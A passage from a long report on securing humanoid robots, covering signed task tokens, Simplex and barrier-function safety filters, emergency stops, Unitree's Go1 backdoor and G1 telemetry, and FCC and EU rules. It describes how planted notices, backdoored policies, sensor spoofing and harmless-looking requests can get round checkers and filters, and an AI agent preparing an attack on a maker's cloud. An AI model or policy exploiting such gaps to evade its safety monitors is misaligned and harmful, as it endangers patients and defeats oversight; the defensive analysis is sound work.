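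Other methods don't need a simulator. *Pre-VLA* (2026) and *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) use a separate network to score proposed movements against the instruction and the camera image. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) compares the gripper's path with one that a vision-language model predicts from the instruction. These methods mainly aim to make robots succeed more often, not to stop attackers. A notice that fools the policy might also fool a learned checker that uses the same camera, and the checker could contain a backdoor of its own.

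*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 150 methods for checking robot policies. It found that verdicts that take fewer resources and come earlier reveal less about whether the robot is doing its task. A rule such as "P1 is on the counter at Station 101" is easy to check in a simulator, which stores every object's position, but a real robot has to estimate P1's position from its sensors.

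The hospital may only need to check the few moments that determine whether a delivery is correct, rather than interpret every movement. The robot could scan the package's barcode when it picks it up, check that it stays within the permitted regions as it walks, and keep its hand closed until a badge reader detects a nurse at Station 101. The last check is possible on robots such as the one running SONIC, where a checker can read the hand-joint angles directly and detect that the hand is about to open.

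This design is hypothetical, but it would stop the red-lanyard policy from handing medicine to a stranger, because a lanyard would not count as a badge. The robot would still need a physical safety check to stop the policy from swinging the package into someone. The survey *Physical AI* describes a related idea, "action contracts", which give every layer of the robot the same intended effects, starting conditions, limits and stopping conditions.

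### When the token is wrong

A gate enforces a mistaken token as strictly as a correct one. Suppose a nurse asks aloud for a delivery to Station 13, the speech software writes "Station 30", and the nurse confirms it without looking closely. The gate will then accept a trip to Station 30 and refuse one to Station 13.

AuthGuard-R tries to prevent this by showing the operator the structured task before signing and asking about anything unclear. For example, it won't issue a token for "bring the package to the office" until it is clear which package and office are meant. This helps only if operators read what they confirm, and an operator who approves dozens of deliveries in a shift may stop reading the tasks.

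Automatic checks may also miss such mistakes. In Wan and colleagues' Code-as-Monitor system, a model writes the rules for monitoring a robot. The system checks that the resulting code runs, but not that it matches what the task requires.

A token can also be too broad. Suppose an operator saves time by issuing one token for 12 packages and 10 stations, with the packages in one list and the stations in another. That token permits 120 package-station pairs, of which only 12 are correct. The false notice would then work, because Station 103 is on the list. The operator could avoid this by listing each package with its station or by signing 12 separate tokens.

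Designers of software agents, programs that use a language model to operate other software, have the same problem. *AGENTCAP* (2026) issues a short-lived signed permission for a particular action, resource and purpose, and limits how often the agent can use it. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the system draws up a coding agent's permissions from the user's request and the names of the project's files, before the agent reads the files' contents, which could include planted instructions. If the agent later needs another permission, the system can ask the user to approve just that one. A robot could likewise fix its token before reading any notices in the corridor.

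### Refusing without stopping all work

Even rare wrongful refusals add up over a delivery with many steps. If a gate checks 40 steps and wrongly refuses each with probability 0.5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one interruption is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

At 200 deliveries a day, there would be about 36 interruptions. Staff would soon be tempted to issue broader tokens, which would reduce the interruptions but also weaken the protection.

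A robot often has better options than refusing an action outright. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI models for robots respond to risk, also includes responses such as asking a question, continuing under extra limits, recovering from a failure and calling a person. *AIRGuard* (2026), a gate for software agents, refers an action to a higher level of review when the agent's existing authority doesn't cover it. A delivery robot could do this by sending its operator a one-line question about Station 103. The operator would answer with a newly signed token, because anyone could give a spoken answer in the corridor.

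The robot also needs a plan for when its token expires. If it reaches Station 101 at 14:31, the gate will block the handover and the robot will still be holding the box of medicine. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorizing a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, going to a marked safe place and asking for help. On a humanoid, the balance controller must also keep working whether or not the gate allows a motion. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends checking a robot's remaining duties when a task ends, such as returning a tool to an authorized person. Here, the remaining duty would be to take the medicine back to the pharmacy.

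An attacker who can't redirect the robot may still try to stop it by putting up repeated false notices, each leading to a refusal and a question for the operator. But refusing the detour to Station 103 doesn't cancel the original task, so the robot can continue to Station 101 and check whether it is really closed.

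## Can a safety filter make an untrusted policy safe to run?

A robot can follow its orders exactly and still knock someone over. A safety filter is meant to prevent this by changing or blocking any proposed motion that would break a physical safety rule. The boldest argument for such filters is that if a small, verified component can always override the learned policy, the policy doesn't need to be trusted, no matter who trained it or whether it contains a backdoor.

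The computer scientist Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the argument with two programs that sort a list, one slow but proven to work and the other fast but too complicated to verify. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or remove any, then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list always comes out correctly sorted, regardless of who wrote the fast program or what they intended.

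A checker can discard a badly sorted list before anyone uses it, but a robot can't undo a blow. It may also be impossible to tell whether a single motor command is correct. Sha's answer is that the checker only needs to establish that, after the command, the machine will still be in a state from which the simple program can keep it safe.

### A simple controller in reserve

This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to change a factory's control software without stopping production. Critical systems at the time often ran the same program on several computers and used the majority's output. If engineers upgraded only one computer, the others outvoted it, and if they upgraded most of them, a bug in the new version could determine the output.

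Simplex instead combines programs that differ. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. On a robot, the learned policy would be the high-performance controller. Let R be the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the robot out of danger. When the robot is in state s and the policy proposes action a, the monitor applies this rule:

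command = a, if next(s, a) is in R; otherwise the safe controller's action

Here next(s, a) is the state that action a would lead to from state s. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the robot is still inside R, because outside R that controller may be unable to keep the robot safe.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a computer keeps correcting it. Audience members could insert any bug into the control software while it ran, and the pole's control never got worse than the safe controller's. A version with three computers also withstood malicious changes by someone with root access to one of them. A standing humanoid has much the same balance problem as the pole, though with far more joints.

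Aircraft use the same principle. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha says the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the backup can handle. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

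A humanoid has no equally simple manoeuvre that works from every pose, so its R is hard to determine. If engineers can prove only a small R, the monitor will keep interrupting the policy's safe motions. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge R for mobile robots by keeping several safe controllers and choosing among them as conditions change. Their system stayed safe when they introduced faults, and it protected a robot from the errors of a controller trained by imitation.

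Another approach is to check the safe controller's plans while the system runs instead of verifying the controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved this method safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In simulation, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on predicting correctly where each plan leads, which is harder for a humanoid in a crowded ward than for aircraft in open sky.

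### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

Simplex replaces the policy's command completely, while a control barrier function usually changes it only slightly. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind and tested it in simulations of cruise control and lane keeping.

The designer first chooses a function h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter then allows h to fall only at a limited rate:

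dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer chooses the gain γ, which is a positive number. When the robot is far from the limit, h is large and the robot can approach quickly, but h falls to zero at the limit, where the robot can't go any closer. The filter picks the command nearest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy this rule, so a proposal that already satisfies it passes through unchanged.

Suppose a robot's arm is 0.5 metres from a person, the minimum distance is 0.2 metres and the gain is 2 per second. Then h is the distance minus the minimum, or 0.3 metres, and the highest speed at which the gap may close is

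2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second

If the policy proposes 1.0 metre per second, the filter cuts it to 0.6. The limit falls as the arm gets closer, reaching 0.2 metres per second at a distance of 0.3 metres. After one second at the highest permitted speeds, the arm is still 0.24 metres away, and in theory it never reaches 0.2 metres.

The limit applies to how fast the gap closes, so the person's movement counts too. If the person leans toward the robot at 0.8 metres per second, the arm must back away at 0.2 metres per second. If something pushes the arm to within 0.15 metres, h becomes −0.05 and the arm must retreat at 0.1 metres per second. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Barrier Functions* that this is an advantage, because the same rule brings a system back after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out of the safe region.

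The guarantee holds only if, in every relevant state, the robot has some command available that satisfies the rule. In the example, the arm has to slow down at 1.2 metres per second squared when it is moving at 0.6 metres per second. With a gain of 10, the permitted speed would be 3 metres per second and the arm would have to brake 25 times as hard. If its motors can't do that, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the rule is still on the robot.

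### A sensor that is wrong by 10 centimetres

The filter works with the measured distance. If the sensor reports that the person is 0.1 metres farther away than they are, the filter makes these decisions:

| Measured distance | True distance | What the filter allows | What it should allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.4 m | Approach at 0.6 m/s | Approach at 0.4 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m | Approach at 0.2 m/s | No approach |
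| 0.2 m | 0.1 m | No approach | Retreat at 0.2 m/s |

The arm can therefore come to half the minimum distance from the person without the filter recording a violation. If the error were 0.2 metres, the arm could touch the person.

If the designer knows the error never exceeds 0.1 metres, the filter can subtract 0.1 from every measurement. The first row's limit then becomes 2 × (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.2) = 0.4 metres per second, which is correct. But when the sensor is accurate, the arm now stops 0.3 metres away instead of 0.2 and may be unable to finish its work.

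*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes a test of this problem on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot had to pass two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The team shifted that estimate sideways by 15 centimetres, and the robot also underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%. It stayed clear of the obstacles in seven of ten runs with a standard barrier function, and in all ten with a version that accounts for the possible error.

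Ten runs are too few to establish a failure rate, and the improved filter uses a neural network that has no formal guarantee. The team's simulations of a small drone, with 1,000 flights per setting, are stronger evidence about the standard filter. When the bound on the position error rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of unsafe flights with the standard filter rose from 0.1% to 17.7%. The improved filter had no unsafe flights at either setting.

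Mathematical guarantees also weaken as errors grow. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that one kind of error-tolerant filter keeps a system within its original limits when errors are small, but only within looser limits when they are larger. An attacker who can falsify sensor readings need not keep the error within the range the designer expected.

### Permitted requests that end in a collision

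An attacker may not need to deceive the sensors to cause a collision. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that ordinary, permitted task requests could bring a humanoid to a state from which its safety filter could not prevent one.

In the paper's example, a robot is delivering medicine in a hospital when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water on the way. The robot can do either task safely on its own. But the errand leaves its arm in a different position, and when it resumes the delivery from there, it hits something. This happens even though the visitor has not broken into anything and the filter has received accurate measurements throughout.

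The team tested seven filters: the control barrier function, two related methods (the Safe Set Algorithm and the Sublevel Safe Set Algorithm), and four variants that loosen their rules when they can't satisfy all of them. In a simulator with a single obstacle, they found a harmful request for every filter. They then picked one case per filter at random and repeated it on a real Unitree G1, using only its upper body and a stationary obstacle. All seven failures also occurred on the robot.

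One cause is a setting called the escape rate, which determines how quickly the filter must reduce the danger. Many of these filters measure danger with a number that combines distance and speed, such as

φ = 0.2 − d + 0.5v

where d is the distance in metres and v the closing speed in metres per second. When φ is positive, the filter makes it fall by at least η per second, where η is the escape rate. For this φ, the arm then has to brake at 2(v + η) metres per second squared or harder.

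Suppose the filter steps in when an arm is 0.25 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 0.8 metres per second. These invented numbers show how η can be set too low or too high. With η = 0.1, the arm initially brakes at 1.8 metres per second squared, then more gently as it slows. It would need 29 centimetres to stop, so it hits the obstacle even though φ has been falling at the required rate. With η = 1, it starts braking at 3.6 metres per second squared and stops within 11 centimetres.

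But if the arm can only brake at 3 in its current pose, the filter has no solution when η = 1, even though steady braking at 3 would also have stopped the arm within 11 centimetres. Whether the robot brakes this way depends on what its programmers told it to do when the filter has no solution.

In one of Bao and colleagues' simulated cases, raising the escape rate first prevented the collision, but raising it further brought the failure back. As the arm moved, the part nearest the obstacle changed from the wrist to the elbow, and the motors could not move every part away equally fast. Only a narrow range of settings worked, and that range differs between tasks and obstacles.

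The filters also plan only one step ahead. A command can be the best response to the current danger and still move the arm into a position with no safe way out.

These results are consistent with the theory of barrier functions, which guarantee safety only if a suitable command always exists. They show that engineers can install a filter on a humanoid without meeting that condition, and that normal use can expose the mistake. Two requests made in good faith could combine in the same way by chance. A malicious policy could exploit this weakness more easily than the visitor could, because it proposes every movement instead of one errand.

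According to the paper's abstract, its automated search for harmful requests found three times as many as random guessing. The body gives a ratio of 1.86, which matches the counts in its table (3,277 against 1,760). The table covers 40 scenarios and the text describes 35, but this doesn't affect the ratio.

The 1,760 is the more worrying number because it means 35% to 40% of randomly chosen requests caused a failure, depending on which number of scenarios is right. However, the team chose these scenarios because they were vulnerable, and a failure could mean only that the robot got stuck without hitting anything. Nobody knows how common such scenarios are in real hospitals. The study also assumes that the attacker knows the filter's exact settings and the position of every obstacle. Bao and colleagues add that the filters are not yet standard on commercial humanoids.

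One suggestion is to block anyone from inserting a new task into a schedule the robot has already accepted. This is easy to do, though it would be inconvenient on a busy ward. A lasting solution would be a filter that looks ahead and keeps a safe way out available, but building one is still a research problem. Another option is a monitor that halts the robot after a collision, but on a humanoid the halt itself can cause a fall.

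### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A switch that cuts the power is a very good safe controller for an industrial arm, because the brakes then engage and hold the arm in place whatever its software is doing. A humanoid has no equivalent, because it stays upright only while its balance software is working.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this difference the "fail-passive gap". In August 2026 their team at Siemens published a feasibility study in which a G1 moved small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre work area. When a light curtain detected someone entering the open side, a certified safety controller sent the robot a stop command by radio.

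The team could use established methods to assess everything up to that command. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, the last part is a pair of switches that disconnect the power, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. On the G1, a program on an ordinary computer and a proprietary balance policy take the place of those switches. Nobody has established a failure rate for either, and no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids exists yet, so Siemens does not claim that the whole system is certified.

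Stopping also takes time, most of which the robot needs to come to rest.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| The safety controller reads the signal and decides | 19–50 ms |
| The command travels by radio | Usually 30–39 ms |
| The robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| The robot comes to a balanced stop | 300–1,000 ms |

The worst case adds up to about 1.1 seconds. Safety engineers assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so someone could cover almost 1.8 metres in that time, more than the width of the work area. The robot may also be walking toward the person.

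How long a stop takes depends on where the robot is in its step. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stop. Braking too hard can also knock it over.

The team also cut the radio link in four ways, three times each. The G1 came to a balanced stop within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials and never fell. However, 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The balance software was also working normally each time, so the trials can't show what happens when it fails or an intruder controls it. Sun and colleagues use a learned monitor to predict whether a stop will succeed, which can reduce the risk but doesn't provide a certified failure rate either.

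A humanoid torso on a heavy wheeled base avoids much of this problem because it stays upright without power. It may be a better choice than legs for a hospital that only needs deliveries on level floors.

### Why a balance policy can't be revoked mid-step

A hospital can withdraw an arm policy's permission at any moment because the balance controller keeps the robot on its feet. If the untrusted program is the balance policy, withdrawing its permission mid-step makes the robot fall, just as cutting the power would. The hospital can safely withdraw that permission at once only if a trusted replacement takes over.

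The replacement must already be running and receiving the same sensor readings, because a robot could fall during the two seconds a program might need to load. In Simplex, the new controller first runs with its output disconnected, and the system switches to it only after that output has settled. A humanoid would also have to wait for a state that the replacement can handle, such as having both feet on the ground.

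If the robot has no replacement policy, an order to revoke the current one should first make the robot stop accepting new tasks, walk to a chair or support frame and sit down. The hospital then removes the policy. Until it does, the hospital depends on a policy it no longer trusts. Designs like SENTINEL, in which one policy controls the whole body, have this problem with every policy they run.

Attackers could also exploit revocation. If a revocation notice could instantly switch off the balance policy, a forged or mistaken one could make every robot in a fleet fall at the same moment. Each robot should therefore check the signature on a revocation notice as carefully as the signature on an update, and no notice should leave it without a working balance controller.

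### Harm that distance and force don't measure

Even a perfect filter enforces only the rules it has. Most physical safety rules limit distance, speed or force, and a robot can do serious harm within all of those limits.

| Proposed motion | Why a distance or force rule allows it | The harm |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a knife past a patient | The hand stays 0.2 m away | A 20 cm blade reaches the patient |
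| Give medicine to a visitor | The arm moves slowly and gently | The wrong person receives it |
| Stand at an open door and record video | The robot touches nobody | It invades a patient's privacy |
| Wait in front of an emergency exit | A robot at rest exerts no force | People can't get out |

A force limit has a similar weakness. A push of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, is harmless from a flat palm but drives the tip of a needle into the skin.

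Engineers can extend the filter to measure distance from the tip of the knife instead of the hand. But the filter then needs to detect the knife and know its length, which usually requires a learned vision model. The strong claim relied on the filter being small enough to verify, and each such addition makes it depend on an unverified component.

According to Or, barrier functions don't determine whether the position estimate is valid, whether the action makes sense or whether the site's rules permit it. Choosing the right recipient is better left to a task check, which compares the proposed handover with the operator's signed instructions. The filter can then stay small and deal only with movement.

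### When the strong claim holds

Sha lists three conditions for trusting a simple component to control a complex one. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component, the simple component must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. On a humanoid, running the filter on a separate computer is the best way to meet the first condition. To meet the second, the filter must finish its calculations on time even if the policy floods it with proposals.

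The policy must also be unable to bypass the filter, for example through direct access to the motors' connection. In the original Simplex design, untrusted programs can communicate with the rest of the system only through the safety unit.

The filter's calculations are right only if its sensor errors stay within a known bound and every state it allows leaves the robot a safe command that its motors can carry out. The robot also needs a trusted way to stop from each of those states, including the middle of a step. An arm on a workbench, with fixed surroundings and a power switch, can meet these conditions. The G1 in the Siemens study doesn't, because its safe stop depends on uncertified software. Even when all the conditions hold, the filter makes the policy safe only from the kinds of harm that the filter measures.

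Finally, the filter and its settings must come through a protected update path. In the example of the arm, the gain and the minimum distance are two numbers in a file. Changing the gain from 2 to 10 raises the permitted speed at half a metre from 0.6 to 3 metres per second. As with a policy's action-scaling values, the signature must cover these settings as well as the program, and the robot must reject old versions of both. A downloaded skill should never be able to supply its own filter settings.

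Bao and colleagues found that the right settings depend on the task and the surroundings, which makes this harder. Fixed settings will be wrong for some rooms, but a robot that accepts new settings easily gives an attacker another way in. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot adjust its settings within a signed range, such as a gain between 1 and 2. The maker knows how hard the arm can brake, and the hospital knows how close its patients will be, so both have a legitimate reason to help set that range.

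## Who should decide what a robot may run: the maker, the owner or the state?

Whoever holds the signing keys for a robot's programs and safety settings decides what it may run. For most robots, that is the maker. Many owners want to install their own software, and governments want a say over suppliers they consider foreign or unsafe.

### The case for each

A maker can test its balance controller, motor firmware and filter settings together, but not with every program an owner might add. If a robot knocks over a patient, the family will probably blame the maker, whoever wrote the software. Owners can also be tricked into approving a fake update with a valid key. Unitree's terms reflect part of this argument for maker control. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an overview from a Czech robotics institute, reports that unauthorized modification voids the warranty and that the terms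 warn about damage from custom software in developer mode. But Unitree's G1 EDU does include a computer for the buyer's own programs.

Owners reply that they paid for the robot and know what they need it for. A laboratory that studies balance has to replace the balance controller, and a hospital may want to keep a robot working after its maker goes out of business. Hugging Face opposes closed app stores on similar grounds, and repair groups such as iFixit have long made the same case for phones and tractors. Security researchers also need access, because they find flaws by inspecting the software.

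One argument for letting the state decide is that the people around a robot chose neither the machine nor its software. Another is that buyers can't tell whether a foreign government could force a supplier to misuse its update channel, which may reach thousands of robots at once. The FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) collects statements in favour of a US restriction on foreign robots. In it, Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies warns that connected robots can map facilities and that someone might manipulate them remotely. Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation says attackers could disable or commandeer them.

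The collection includes only supporters of the restriction, and some of them stand to gain from it. Boston Dynamics competes with Unitree, and Evan Beard, who runs the American company Standard Bots, welcomed the restriction partly because it would stop "foreign-subsidized robots" from dominating the market. These interests are a reason to check whether the policy fits the security argument, though they don't make that argument wrong.

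### A service the manual didn't mention

Letting only the maker sign software works if the maker is honest and keeps its keys safe. With its four-legged Go1, Unitree at least failed to keep its keys safe.

In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who later disclosed UniPwn, reported a remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 robot dog. The service came pre-installed and started when the robot detected an internet connection, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. Anyone with a valid key could reach the robot and the network it was on. The advisory *CVE-2025-2894* adds that the Go1's documentation did not disclose the service and that Unitree didn't ask owners to opt in or out.

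John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called this an "intentional and dangerous breach", while Unitree calls it a vulnerability. In a statement reproduced in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company says hackers illegally obtained the management key for a third-party service and used it to control robots and watch their video. Unitree cancelled the access token two days after the report and later shut the service down. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), the company also said that its newer robots, including the humanoids, were unaffected and that such services are common on robots.

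The public evidence is as consistent with an undisclosed support tool as with deliberate spying. Makris later asked whether Unitree introduces such flaws on purpose or through sloppy development, and called both answers "equally bad". That is nearly true for an owner, because an intruder gets the same access either way, but intent matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to exclude a supplier.

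As with UniPwn, a signature check would not have helped, because the service was part of Unitree's own software. If the robot had refused software that Unitree had not signed, owners could not have installed a version without the service and could only have kept the robot off the internet.

### What the G1 sends home

The G1 also sends telemetry, or data about itself, to outside servers. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) writes in *Cybersecurity AI* that the robot connected within five seconds of starting and sent a report every 300 seconds. On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches recorded ten minutes of this data inside the robot, before encryption. The recording contained battery readings, the robot's tilt, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of services, and processor and memory use.

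That recording did not confirm that the G1 was sending sound or pictures. The abstract of the longer Alias Robotics report by Mayoral-Vilches lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted, but the shorter paper says the inspection was too limited to confirm this. The microphones, camera and laser scanner published data on the robot's internal network, and the robot had software for streaming video to a cloud service, but the papers don't establish that it sent any video.

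The paper gives a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection. If sustained for 300 seconds, that comes to about 39 megabytes, far more than a list of temperatures and voltages needs. The difference remains unexplained. The rate may have been a brief peak, or the connection may have carried other data.

Unitree disputes the accusation. It said in September 2025 that its robots work offline by default and connect only after the user sets up and authorizes the connection. They may then send basic information, such as the serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's own region, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*. Unitree says it collects no private or sensitive data without consent.

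The two accounts overlap, since battery levels and joint temperatures arguably count as health status, but they differ mainly on consent. Unitree treats connecting the robot as authorization, while Mayoral-Vilches found no notice and no way to turn the reports off. CIIRC points out that the direct evidence comes mostly from these two papers and nobody has repeated the work at scale on other firmware versions. It also notes that motor data alone can reveal a building's layout and routines if collected for long enough.

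Alias Robotics has its own interest here, because it develops the AI security tools that the paper recommends. But the paper also calls the security architecture of Unitree's G1 the most mature that Alias has seen in a commercial robot.

The telemetry dispute bears on who should hold the keys. An owner who watches the network can see where the data goes and how much is sent, but encryption hides the contents. Mayoral-Vilches could read them only by working inside the robot. If the G1 had run only Unitree's programs, its owners would have had to rely on the company's account of what the data contained.

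Owners can limit what data a robot sends out of the building without changing its software. CIIRC recommends treating a G1 as an untrusted machine on its own network segment, with no direct internet access and a firewall that blocks all traffic not on an approved list. Keeping the robot entirely offline protects data better but cuts it off from updates. Modifying the firmware is the hardest option, because the G1 restarts stopped processes and encrypts its configuration files.

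Mayoral-Vilches also ran an AI agent on the G1 that used the robot's position and credentials to prepare an attack on Unitree's cloud, without carrying it out. A maker could fairly cite this as a reason to restrict what owners run. But a thief with one robot could prepare the same attack, so the better remedy is for the cloud to limit each robot to its own data.

### One key or ten thousand

The choice of key holder also affects how many robots fail together. Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 robots and has a 0.1% chance each year of losing control of the single key that covers them all. If each robot's owner held a separate key instead, each owner might have a 2% chance. With these invented figures, the maker's key would expose an average of 10 robots a year and the owners' keys 200, but losing the maker's key would expose all 10,000 at once.

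But the maker's average combines many years in which no robots are exposed with a rare year in which all 10,000 are. A single hospital is safer with the maker's key, but a government that fears a coordinated attack may prefer the 200 separate accidents.

### The American test is where the robot was built

The US government took over part of this decision on 28 July 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, keeps a "Covered List" of products that it may not authorize. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import, market or sell them in the country. The FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices", a category that includes humanoids, to the list (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*, 2026). The law required it to do so after a group of national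 security agencies judged the risk unacceptable.

The new entry applies according to where a robot was produced, whatever the maker's nationality, and doesn't name Unitree or China. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a domestic robot must come from a US factory, and American parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries don't count as American, so an American company that buys its motors in Germany could fail the test.

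The definition of a covered robot mentions AI model weights, but Sidley points out that coverage depends entirely on the hardware's origin. The listing would not apply to a humanoid built in an American factory from American parts, even if it ran a foreign AI model with a backdoor, while a carefully secured humanoid from Japan would need an exception.

Only the Department of War can grant that exception, called a Conditional Approval. Applications are due by 1 January 2028. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) lists what applicants must disclose, including:

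- a detailed bill of materials and the country of origin of every component
- who is responsible for software updates
- the origin of the onboard software and firmware
- any part that depends on a single supplier
- owners, directors and any foreign government influence
- a timetable for manufacturing the robot in the United States

These records would help trace a faulty component or an unknown update server, but nothing on the list requires a maker to show that its robots reject forged updates. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes the process as closer to a manufacturing commitment than a technical security audit.

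The agencies' evidence included UniPwn, the Go1 service and the flaw that exposed about 7,000 household robots. The incidents were real, but a domestic maker could make all the same mistakes. The Vision 60, made by the American company Ghost Robotics, also lacked basic login checks. Some critics therefore see the rule as "market protectionism", as IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block* reports. The rule addresses the fear that a foreign state could control a supplier, but it is a poor measure of whether a particular robot is secure.

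The GUARD Act, a bill from June 2026, would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries, according to The Washington Times (2026). A review could distinguish a well-made robot from a badly made one if the agencies examined the software.

### Robots already in use

The listing doesn't affect robots that people already own. Shops may keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorized earlier, and federal agencies may still buy foreign robots, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). A flawed model authorized in 2025 can therefore stay on sale, while a safer successor would need an exception.

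The listing nearly stopped security updates too. Under FCC rules in effect since December 2025, makers can't use the normal procedure for modifying authorized equipment once it is on the Covered List, even for a security patch. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspended that prohibition on the same day as the listing. Until at least 1 January 2029, robots authorized before 28 July 2026 may receive software and firmware updates that reduce harm to US consumers. The waiver covers security patches and updates that keep a robot working, but it is less clear whether it covers a learned policy that gives the robot a new ability.

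The FCC has extended a similar waiver for drones from 2027 to 2029, so a further extension for robots is plausible, but a hospital that expects to use a humanoid for ten years can't count on it.

Hardware changes fall outside the waiver, which matters for flaws in a chip's permanent start-up code. In October 2026 the FCC allowed hardware changes to an already authorized robot for the first time, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. Permanent rules are still pending.

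The FCC has also proposed lowering the limit on foreign robots imported for research and development from 4,000 to 40. Forty would be enough for a laboratory that takes apart one or two, but too few for a company testing a fleet.

### The European approach

The European Union sets duties for everyone who sells robots there, wherever the robots are built. The two laws that matter most for a humanoid are the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts, and the Machinery Regulation, which covers machines that can hurt people.

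| Duty | Law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 |
| Protect safety software and record changes to it | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Deliver secure updates throughout a support period | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 |

These dates come from the laws as the EU adopted and corrected them. Later amendments can change the dates, so a maker should check the current consolidated texts.

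Under the reporting duty, a maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty doesn't cover every flaw that a researcher finds, and UniPwn would have triggered it only if Unitree had learned of real attacks.

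From December 2027, makers must also fix flaws without delay and have a policy for handling reports from outsiders. Both requirements would have applied to UniPwn. Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society.

Makers must distribute security updates securely and, normally, for free. They must support a product for at least five years unless it is expected to be used for less time. A humanoid sold in Europe in December 2027 should therefore get security updates until December 2032, almost four years after the guaranteed end of the American waiver. The duty applies to each robot sold after the start date, even if the model is older. A robot sold earlier is exempt from most of the Act unless someone substantially modifies it, though the reporting duty still covers it.

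The Cyber Resilience Act leaves users some control over what a product runs. It requires products to protect their programs and settings against changes the user has not authorized, which assumes that users may authorize some changes. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, but the user must be able to turn them off or postpone them. The Act also limits data collection to what the product needs for its purpose. That limit would be a useful test for the G1's telemetry, because Unitree would have to justify each kind of data it collects.

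The Machinery Regulation is stricter about software that keeps people safe, which would almost certainly include a balance controller or safety filter. The maker must identify this software and protect it against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must record legitimate and illegitimate changes to it. The regulation doesn't prohibit owners from changing such software, but an owner that makes a substantial change, such as a hospital, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. These include assessing the risks again, which few hospitals could do for a walking robot.

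### Standards and Chinese rules

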